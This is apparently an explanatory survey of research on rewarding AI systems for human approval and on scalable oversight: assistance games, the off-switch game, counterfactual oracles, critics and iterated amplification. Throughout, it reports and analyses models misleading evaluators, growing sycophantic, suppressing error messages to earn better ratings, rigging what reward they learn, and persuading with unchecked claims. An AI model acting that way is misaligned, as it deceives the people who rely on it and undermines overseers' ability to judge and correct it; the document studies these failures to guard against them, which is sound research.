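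The researchers also tried to detect wrong answers from the model's internal activity, but their detector did little better than guessing. A similar detector had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. Success at detecting planted deception is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch misleading answers that emerge from ordinary training.

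At normal reading speed, evaluators could read perhaps a fifth of the passage in three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's own argument and quotations. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test more or less capable evaluators. The reward for programs was also a stand-in for human judgement, although real people gave the final verdicts.

### Rewarding correct answers instead

In a further run, the researchers rewarded an answer about a passage only if it was correct, and a program only if it passed every test. People judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions from the main experiment. The models got more answers right, so the training procedure itself worked. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards.

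The comparison suggests that the imperfect rewards caused most of the damage. The researchers used the same starting models and the same kind of training, and the models misled people far less when convincing falsehoods earned no reward. The interpretation is fairly simple for programs, because both rewards depended on tests and differed mainly in how many a program had to pass. The evaluators' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely.

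The results from the passages are less certain. The new reward did not depend on the argument, and many evaluators found the explanations so unconvincing that they marked themselves unsure. The run thus removed both the reward for falsehoods and the reward for sounding convincing. Rewarding arguments that are both convincing and right would separate the two effects, but developers can only do this where they already know the answers.

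### How persuasive current systems are

The models in that experiment were small and are now several generations old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

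The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points relative to the control group. Randomly recruited members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After two coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

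The AI systems apparently won because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

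In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence. When the researchers asked again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a second donation.

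The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers by text, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that friends or face-to-face persuaders may do better against AI. The systems were also told to persuade, so the results don't show whether training on approval made them good at it.

These people gave opinions on policies with no official right answer, and nobody paid them to find errors. Their change of opinion is not a false positive rate, and a professional evaluator might be much harder to persuade. The readers and programmers in the earlier experiment had a financial reason to be right, and training the model still made them worse at judging its output. But they had only minutes and faced much weaker models. Neither experiment tested a current model against an expert with a full day and a search engine.

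Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest limiting the length of an argument, or refusing to count any claim that the evaluator hasn't verified. A listener who hears 37 claims in 14 minutes has about 23 seconds for each, too little to check most of them. Limiting length alone would not be enough, since the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as the best debaters in the study.

### When feedback makes answers more accurate

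Sharma and colleagues' data also support the view that human feedback can make models more truthful. Other things being equal, raters favored truthful responses, and they usually preferred a well-explained correction to convincing agreement with the mistake. When the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the selected responses were less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes about who had written a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes about poems' authorship more often, and tailored praise also became more common.

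*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a formal analysis from 2026, helps to explain how feedback can work in both directions. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises it, the direction of change depends on how agreement and reward go together in the answers of the starting policy. If an answer either agrees with the user or does not, and the starting policy agrees with probability *p*, light training changes the share of agreeing answers by roughly

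(1/β) · *p*(1 − *p*) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for not agreeing).

So if raters on average prefer corrections, light training makes the model less sycophantic. The effect of heavier training depends less on the average rewards and more on the highest-rewarded answers of each kind. Suppose that a user states a misconception and the starting policy agrees 20% of the time. Half of its agreeing answers are clumsy and get a reward of 0, and half are eloquent and get 2. Every correction gets 1.5. The average reward for agreeing is 1, so light training (β = 2) reduces agreement slightly, from 20% to 18%. Heavier training (β = 0.1) favors the eloquent answers so strongly that the policy agrees 95% of the time.

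The raters and their preferences are the same in both cases. Feedback improves accuracy as long as raters recognise even the best-presented errors, and most errors of early models were probably not well presented. It stops helping on questions where raters prefer some falsehood to the truth, provided that the policy can find that falsehood and training optimises strongly enough for approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) acknowledges that its formal analysis assumes unlimited preference data and a perfectly optimised policy. The correction it proposes to the reward remains untested.

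Heavy selection doesn't always cause such a reversal. Sharma and colleagues had a model instructed to be sycophantic write 4,096 responses to each misconception, then used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best one. The selected responses were less sycophantic than the model's usual ones. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of them were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a selector that always preferred truthful responses.

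## Inferring what the human wants, and removing the incentive to influence them

Training on approval goes wrong when people approve of answers they would reject if they knew more. Another approach treats people's choices as evidence of what they want, and rewards the system for providing that. A user who likes a flattering falsehood may want flattery, which the answer provides. But they may instead want the truth and have missed the error, in which case the answer doesn't give them what they want.

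### Inverse reinforcement learning and the assistance game

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. If a person makes coffee every morning, the algorithm infers that she values coffee. To do this it needs a model of how people's choices follow from their goals. The simplest model assumes that people always choose the best action. A common alternative, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they choose better actions more often and seldom make costly mistakes. (The Bradley-Terry formula behind most reward models has the same form for a choice between two options.)

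*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from her behavior. If a robot watches her make coffee and copies her reward, it will want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have coffee. The method also assumes that she acts as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare beans are, and a good pupil would ask what the buttons do.

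They therefore propose a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. At the start, a parameter θ that describes what the human wants is drawn at random. The human knows θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. In every round, both players see the state of the world, act, and observe each other's actions. Both receive the same reward, which depends on θ, so the robot does well only if the human gets what she wants.

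In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, so two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot infers a clear preference and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses her 0.02 points on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's, so she does better by teaching the robot than by making the items she likes best. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot estimated the reward more accurately from demonstrations chosen to teach than from demonstrations that only maximised it.

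### Why uncertainty gives a reason to ask

The same four researchers worked out when a robot gains by consulting a person in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose it thinks that an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 points to her and a 30% chance of costing her 20. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

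on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action and she allows it only when it is good for her, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The 6 extra points come from her knowledge of what she wants. A robot that was already certain would gain nothing by asking.

If the person gives the wrong response with probability *e*, asking is worth 7(1 − *e*) − 6*e*, which is better than acting at once as long as *e* is below about 46%. But if the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, it should ask only if she errs less than about 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. So a system has less reason to defer to people as it becomes more confident about their goals, or as it comes to see them as less reliable.

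For a system that answers questions, θ might describe whether a patient wants reassurance or an accurate prognosis. If the system can't tell, it can ask. Once it knows she wants the prognosis, it can draw on its own medical knowledge, even if she couldn't check the answer. If she wants the truth, a convincing false prognosis gets no reward in an assistance game, even if she never finds out it was false, whereas RLHF would reward it.

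That is an advantage, but the game doesn't include a way to deliver such a reward, and developers can't observe θ either. The system has to estimate θ from what people say and do, using a model of how they behave, so any error in that model can become an error in the goal.

Scale is also a problem. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments mostly used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible reward parameters. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that planning is still too slow to do while the robot is running, though it gives an exact solution for games in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game. They are guaranteed only relative to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum, and their average shortfall from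 that level shrinks as more rounds are played.

Asking well-aimed questions already helps in robotics. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot identify which aspects of a task a person's teaching had left unclear and ask about those. When the robot could ask only a few questions, this beat a standard method of choosing them by up to 30.8% in simulation. In a study with users, telling them what each question was about improved the results further.

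### When the model of the person is wrong

Suppose that a system wants to know whether a rater prefers accurate answers or confident ones, and starts out thinking that each is equally likely. It shows her ten pairs like the one in the 70% example, a hedged right answer against a confident wrong one, and she picks the confident answer seven times. The system assumes that raters choose the kind of answer they want 80% of the time. Each confident choice then multiplies the odds that she wants confidence by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each accurate choice divides them by 4. The result is

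4⁷ / 4³ = 4⁴ = 256 to 1,

so the system is 99.6% sure that she wants confident answers.

Now suppose that raters who want accuracy manage to pick the accurate answer in such pairs only 30% of the time, because the falsehoods are convincing. Those who want confidence still choose it 80% of the time. The odds that she wants accuracy are now

(0.3/0.2)³ × (0.7/0.8)⁷ ≈ 3.38 × 0.39 ≈ 1.3 to 1.

The same ten choices now give a 57% probability that she wants accuracy. With 100 pairs in the same proportions, the correct calculation would raise that probability to 94%, while the mistaken one would give odds of about 10²⁴ to 1 that she wants confidence.

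The damage comes from assuming that raters usually recognise what they want. Misjudging how often they make mistakes is much less serious. If the system had assumed a reliability of 60%, the odds would still have been about 5 to 1 in favour of confidence, and at 90% they would have been 6,561 to 1. Skalse and Abate (2024) note more generally, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that if people really are Boltzmann-rational, an algorithm that assumes the wrong amount of noise still ranks policies correctly.

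The system can't learn the raters' weaknesses from their choices alone. In the example, it had to know that people who want confidence choose it 80% of the time. If they chose it 70% of the time, both hypotheses would predict the same choices, and no number of comparisons could separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this difficulty is general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, somebody who pursues a goal perfectly behaves just like somebody who has the opposite goal and always does the worst thing for it.

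A preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the second explanation, even though it seems contrived, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost no complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers must supply assumptions about how people err, which observation alone can't provide. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. It is less clear whether these shared assumptions cover the mistakes people make about subjects they don't understand.

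On longer tasks, inverse reinforcement learning can also go wrong because it usually assumes a discount rate, which is how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate prove that standard methods can infer a badly wrong reward if this rate is off by any amount, however small. For example, a reward function might include a bonus of 950,000 points for entering some state and a penalty of 1,000,000 for leaving it one step later. If each step of delay multiplies value by 0.95, the two cancel and don't affect behaviour. If the factor is 0.96, the penalty outweighs the bonus by 10,000 points, a difference that may exceed all the other rewards. This is a worst case, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out strange reward functions in advance might avoid it, as long as the true one isn't ruled out too.

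### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even a rater with excellent judgement can reward the wrong thing if she sees only part of what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this mathematically. In its model, the system knows the full state of the world, but the rater sees only some observations, such as a log file. She gives feedback based on what she believes probably happened, so RLHF favours the policy whose results look best to her.

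A policy's results can look better than they are (overestimation) or worse than they are (underestimation). The researchers compare the policy that looks best with the policy that really is best, and define two failures:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy increases the average overestimation, and looks better as a result of training on appearances.
- Overjustification: the policy reduces the average underestimation, but earns less true reward.

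In the paper's example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because hidden errors are harder to repair, while no attempt is worth 0. The log is empty both when the assistant hides an error and when it never tries. If the user thinks these are equally likely, she values an empty log at −3. The assistant therefore gets a higher rating for hiding the error than for showing it, as long as she puts the chance of a hidden error below five in six.

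Overjustification happens when the user is too suspicious. A second installation produces no message when it succeeds, and the user dislikes long logs. But if she tends to take silence as a sign that the assistant skipped the job, the assistant does better by printing a long log, which is honest but leaves her worse off.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not the policy that is best. How good a policy looks, minus how good it is, equals its overestimation minus its underestimation. The policy trained on appearances looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation than the best policy, less underestimation, or both.

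An obvious remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the human could see and what she would believe. In four small simulations, an algorithm with this information found the best policy three times and standard RLHF never did, although the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck.

Other cases have no such remedy. The system can learn from feedback only the average value that the human attaches to the events she thinks might lie behind an observation. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. If the user thinks both equally likely and values each at 6, she gives the same feedback as somebody who values success with suppressed errors at 20 and ordinary success at −8, because both pairs average 6. A system that settles on the second set of values will suppress errors, and unlimited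 feedback would not correct it, even if it knew the human's beliefs perfectly. In general, feedback can't distinguish between two sets of values if their difference averages to the same constant under her belief for every observation she could make. The second example has no harmful ambiguity of this kind, and feedback is enough to recover her goals.

Letting the human ask the system about what she couldn't see would help if the system answered truthfully, but it might learn to tell her what she would have believed without asking. Lang and colleagues also leave out systems that describe their own results to the evaluator. Systems that answer questions do mostly that, so their examples probably understate the problem.

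### Influence over what the system learns

So far the human's goals have stayed fixed while the system tried to discover them. But a system that acts while it is still learning may influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor only 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the higher-scoring goal by choosing to ask the mother.

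They call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function that it expects to end up with on average. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not alter it. Formally, some fixed rule P(*R* | μ) must give the probability of each reward function *R* in each possible environment μ, and the agent's beliefs after a history *h* must follow from it:

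P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) · P(μ | *h*), summed over the environments.

If the parents always agree, asking either of them only tells the child which kind of family this is, and the process is uninfluenceable.

The researchers trained simple agents on a grid version of the example, with a penalty of 0.1 points per step. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. Its reward was an even mixture of the two goals until it asked, so it went straight for the banker's money, and its reward came to 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points. By the parents' standard it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9. When the mother would say "banker", the agent went to ask her even though it could already predict her answer. The extra steps reduced its reward from 9.9 to 9.5.

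An agent can still have an incentive to influence what it is rewarded for, even if it can't change the average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can instead arrange to earn the reward if the other side wins. Each color is still the rewarded side half the time, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

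An assistance game avoids this in theory, because θ is fixed before the robot does anything. In practice, avoiding it again depends on the model of the human. Suppose a system can predict that flattery will lead a user to say he prefers short, confident answers. If it still counts his statement as evidence of a preference he had all along, it can use flattery to steer itself towards a goal that is easier to satisfy.

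Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual fix. An agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If its goal is instead the reward that people would have written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. This approach requires developers to settle a great deal beforehand. If people can modify the learning process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly rig it, so protecting the goal from the agent also makes the goal harder for people to correct.

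### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply the counterfactual idea to an oracle, a system that can only answer questions. An oracle can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. If its reward depends on whether a prediction comes true, it may gain by choosing one that readers will make come true.

Their counterfactual oracle predicts some quantity, such as a company's profit. A random mechanism occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores it once the true value is known. In all other cases, the oracle gets a reward of zero and is switched off before anyone reads its answer.

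Let *p* be the probability of erasure, and let the score be −(*F* − *o*)², so that larger errors cost more. Let *m* be the average value of *F* in the erased cases and *v* its variance. Then

expected reward = *p* · [−*v* − (*m* − *o*)²] + (1 − *p*) · 0.

Nobody reads *o* in the erased cases, so it can't change *m* or *v*. The oracle can affect only (*m* − *o*)², which is smallest when *o* = *m*. A manipulative answer could change the world only when people read it, and in those cases the reward is zero whatever happens. If it differs from *m*, it also makes the oracle less accurate in the erased cases. The best answer is the same for any *p* above zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing causes: the state of the actual world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle no longer has an incentive to influence it.

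The argument holds only if the answer does not affect whether an erasure happens and cannot manipulate the automatic scorer. The oracle must also optimize only for the reward on the current question. Finally, people must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, since the first might then be predicting a world in which they read the second one's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling. Publishing one changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If the oracle published a prediction of 6 for a company that would have made 6, the company made 7.8. An oracle scored on published answers could predict 10.5 and be right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero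 on hidden answers but not on published ones.

So users learn what would happen if nobody read the answer, which may differ from what will happen. This is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want someone to act on the predictions so that they don't come true. But it is a drawback for an investor who wants to know next quarter's actual profit.

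The larger drawback is that the design limits which questions people can ask, because a machine must be able to score the answer without anyone reading it. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, somebody must test the treatment when an erasure occurs. A question about whether an argument is sound, or what a government ought to do, has no outcome that the machine can record. Because the design replaces the evaluator's verdict with ground truth, it helps least with the questions that people need the most help judging.

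It also learns slowly. Only erased answers provide a training signal, so if 1% of answers are erased, 1,000 training examples take about 100,000 questions. Erasing more would speed up training but deprive users of more answers. Questions about the next decade also take a decade to score. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Users then lose no answers, but the result depends on how well the system models a world that nobody observes.

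Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a second design for questions that the first can't handle. People read every answer, but the oracle has to choose from a short list of answers they consider safe. For example, they could ask which of several research projects to support, fund the recommended one and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The short list limits how much an answer can manipulate its readers. But a recommended project may succeed because people believed the recommendation, and the reward again depends on whether people can tell which project did better.

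## Helping the evaluator with critiques and smaller questions

Developers can try to help people judge an answer before turning their verdict into a reward. The help usually comes from another AI model or another copy of the model that wrote the answer. It is useful only if it is easier to judge than the answer itself. For example, finding a bug in a long program may take hours, but confirming it may take a minute once somebody points to the faulty line.

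### Critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to point out flaws in summaries. People looked for flaws either unaided or with eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries instead of 54%, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

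More critiques don't necessarily improve judgement, because people may accept false ones. The researchers therefore asked some writers to plant a flaw in a summary. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers considered 71% of the assisted readers' critiques valid, against 73% for unassisted readers, so the extra critiques were about as good as the others. But even with help, readers missed more than half of the planted flaws, in a task that took them ten minutes at most.

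A model may also detect a flaw without explaining it. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of using a model to choose between two summaries. One relied on the model's own estimate of whether each summary contained flaws, and the other on how serious people considered the flaws described in its critiques. Using the model's estimate led to better choices, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models. Critiques may therefore leave out problems that the model could have reported.

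In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described them, and rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers then trained the critic on these ratings with RLHF. The contractors knew where the bug was, so they could tell which critiques had found it. Without planted bugs, raters agreed with each other less and the resulting critics were much worse.

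CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But its critiques contained invented bugs and trivial complaints more often than human ones did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. When people edited CriticGPT's drafts, the results were about as thorough as the model's own critiques and had fewer invented bugs.

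The critic also found problems in ordinary training data that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Convincing but false critiques could also have lowered some of the ratings.

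A test with known correct answers was less encouraging. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was right, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to obtain each pair but gave the critic only one attempt. Still, this test comes closest to measuring what matters for training, which is whether the right answer gets the higher reward. More recently, Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique could help a weak AI judge, provided the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims.

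The earlier bluffing example shows how much a critic could change the incentives. The evaluator there accepted 70% of falsehoods and 90% of true answers. Suppose that a critic exposes half of the falsehoods that the evaluator would have accepted, but also talks the evaluator out of a tenth of the true answers. The acceptance rates fall to 35% and 81%. Bluffing still gets more approval than "I don't know", which the evaluator accepts 20% of the time. But if "I don't know" scores zero and each rejected answer costs one point, the expected scores become

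falsehood: 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30

true answer: 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62.

Without the critic, bluffing was still rewarded under the same penalty. So a critic that misses half the falsehoods and sometimes invents flaws can still be useful, as long as it lowers the acceptance of falsehoods much more than that of truths.

### Iterated amplification

Critiques help when a person can recognise a flaw once somebody points it out. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks too large for a person to check this way. A person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer directly. In the next round, copies of the improved model answer the smaller questions, so the person can take on a harder question.

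One of their examples compares two designs for a public transport system. Suppose a city is choosing between a tramline and a busway, with the following invented figures.

In the first round, the person wants to know what the tramline would cost to build, which the model can't estimate reliably. But it can answer simpler questions. One copy gives the cost of similar lines as €40 million per kilometre, another gives the length of the route as 15 kilometres, and a third gives the added cost of its bridge as €100 million. The person combines these into an estimate of €700 million (15 × 40 + 100). After training on many such questions and answers, the model can estimate building costs in one step.

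In the second round, the person asks which design would be cheaper over 30 years. Copies of the improved model estimate that the tramline would cost €700 million to build and €20 million a year to run, and the busway €300 million and €40 million. The person works out the totals, ignoring interest:

tramline: 700 + 30 × 20 = €1,300 million

busway: 300 + 30 × 40 = €1,500 million.

The model now learns to compare lifetime costs directly. In a third round, the person could use that comparison to decide which design is better overall, weighing cost against comfort, reliability and the needs of different passengers. Christiano and colleagues hope the model would learn these value judgements along with the facts.

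In practice the rounds overlap, and a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so the person doesn't have to do it every time. If every question splits into four, an answer rests on 16 small answers after two rounds and about a million after ten. That is more than anyone could read, but the person sees only four at a time.

In this version of the method, the model only learns to predict the combined answer, so it isn't rewarded for persuading anyone. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that many applications would instead learn a reward from the person and the copies, and train the model to maximise it. The model would then once again be rewarded for any false answer that the person and the copies together accepted.

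They tested the method on five computational puzzles, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. In one puzzle, the model had to find where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. For 16 shuffles, the algorithm splits the question into where the item is after eight and where an item starting there would be after eight more. Across the puzzles, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split questions, while ordinary training required tens of millions of solved examples.

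The results show that a model can build up from easy questions to hard ones without anyone supplying answers to the hard ones. But each puzzle came with a known way to split it into smaller questions, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether people can split real questions.

### How errors spread

Splitting a question creates more places for mistakes. If an answer needs 20 independent sub-answers, and each is right 98% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is

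0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

For an answer that depends on 20 sub-answers to be right 90% of the time, each sub-answer would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Without correction, errors accumulate quickly over several rounds. If the next question needs 20 answers that are each 67% reliable, all of them will be right only about 0.03% of the time.

For many questions, an error in a sub-answer need not make the final answer wrong. In the transport example, an error of €5 million in one design's yearly running cost would not change which design is cheaper. A person may also notice when sub-answers contradict each other. In Christiano and colleagues' puzzles, the algorithm returned a question mark in such cases instead of guessing, and accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next.

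Another remedy is to ask three copies of the model each sub-question and take the majority answer. If the copies made independent mistakes, this would raise the reliability of each sub-answer from 98% to about 99.9%, and of the whole answer from 67% to about 98%. But copies of the same model are likely to share many mistakes, and if all three always give the same answer, voting doesn't improve reliability.

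Some questions may not divide into easier ones. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change, which may depend on complex economic questions that may in turn depend on predictions about the climate. McAleese and colleagues note that a bug can be spread over many lines of a program, so a reviewer who examines the lines separately might approve every one.

Christiano and colleagues answer part of this worry by arguing that the division doesn't have to be efficient. If a person with ten copies of the model does even 10% better than one copy, the model can learn from the difference. They point out that organisations often outperform individuals, even though people in organisations have conflicting interests and the copies would not. This argument is persuasive for large tasks with separable parts, such as cost estimates, but weaker when the difficulty is in seeing how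 the parts fit together, because the person still has to do that.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds on the reward learning behind RLHF. In the recursive version, trained systems help people give feedback to the next system. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes people training the first system on their own, then training each later system on a harder task with help from the previous one.

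In the transport example, engineers could first train an assistant to check building costs, since they can grade its work against finished projects. They could then use the assistant to help them judge complete transport plans, and train a planning system on those judgements. Iterated amplification would instead train a model to reproduce the answer that a person and several copies of the model reach together. Recursive reward modelling rewards the planner for whatever plan the assisted person likes best, so the planner may find better plans than that person could have made. It may also find plans with flaws that neither the person nor the assistant notices.

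CriticGPT is a first step of this kind. The next step might be to train critics of critiques, as Saunders and colleagues suggest. McAleese and colleagues did not know when another step would be worthwhile or whether critiques could support it. They also did not train a coding model on the assisted verdicts, so their study doesn't show that better reviews lead to better code.

A further difficulty is that people's approval also trains the assistants. If raters can't check a critique, they may reward one that sounds expert, and the critic may learn to sound expert instead of finding flaws. Planted bugs reduce this problem because they give raters something definite to look for. But people can plant only the kinds of flaws they can think of, and CriticGPT did learn to overlook types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. (Rewarding a critic for defeating an answer, as in debate, creates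 different incentives.)

An assistant's mistakes can also do more damage than an individual rater's. If all the raters rely on an assistant that overlooks one kind of flaw, their errors no longer average out. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones.

### What people do with the help

Some of the evidence that assistance improves people's judgement may have a simpler explanation. In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman's group, people who chatted with a model got more exam questions right than either people or the model did alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The researchers suggest that many participants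 answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model.

That strategy could produce the whole gain. Suppose a person answers 100 questions with four options each. They know 43 of the answers and guess the rest, getting 14 of those right, for a total of 57. The model gets 33 of the 43 right and 33 of the 57 the person doesn't know, for a total of 66. If the person answers the 43 and copies the model on the rest, they get 43 + 33 = 76 right. These figures are close to those in the experiment (57.2%, 65.6% and 75.4%), even though the person caught none of the model's mistakes on the questions they couldn't answer themselves.

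Harder questions may lead to longer conversations, so the reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. But the pattern was absent in a second task about long stories, where participants didn't have time to read the story and so would rarely have known the answer themselves. If people do rely on the model in this way, accuracy will rise as models improve, but nobody will catch the remaining errors.

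Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered hard two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone got 75% right, but people who chatted with it got only 69%. People who also saw the model's arguments for both options got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

The main experiment gave 106 freelancers more time. Each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

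The research questions made no significant difference. People who received them got 73% right, and the others got 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting every answer without any research.

On average, doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as support. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Somebody who searches carefully and finds nothing against an answer can reasonably become slightly more confident in it. But careful searches should sometimes expose a wrong answer, and confidence should then fall sharply. On the log-odds scale that the researchers used, somebody who correctly weighed what they found would on average lose confidence in wrong answers.

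Poor guidance from GPT-4 was part of the problem. Where its answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer, and only 55% of those it had marked as high priority. This matters for any method that splits a question into smaller ones, because a person who doesn't know the subject may not know which smaller questions are worth asking, and a model that has made a mistake may also fail to identify them.

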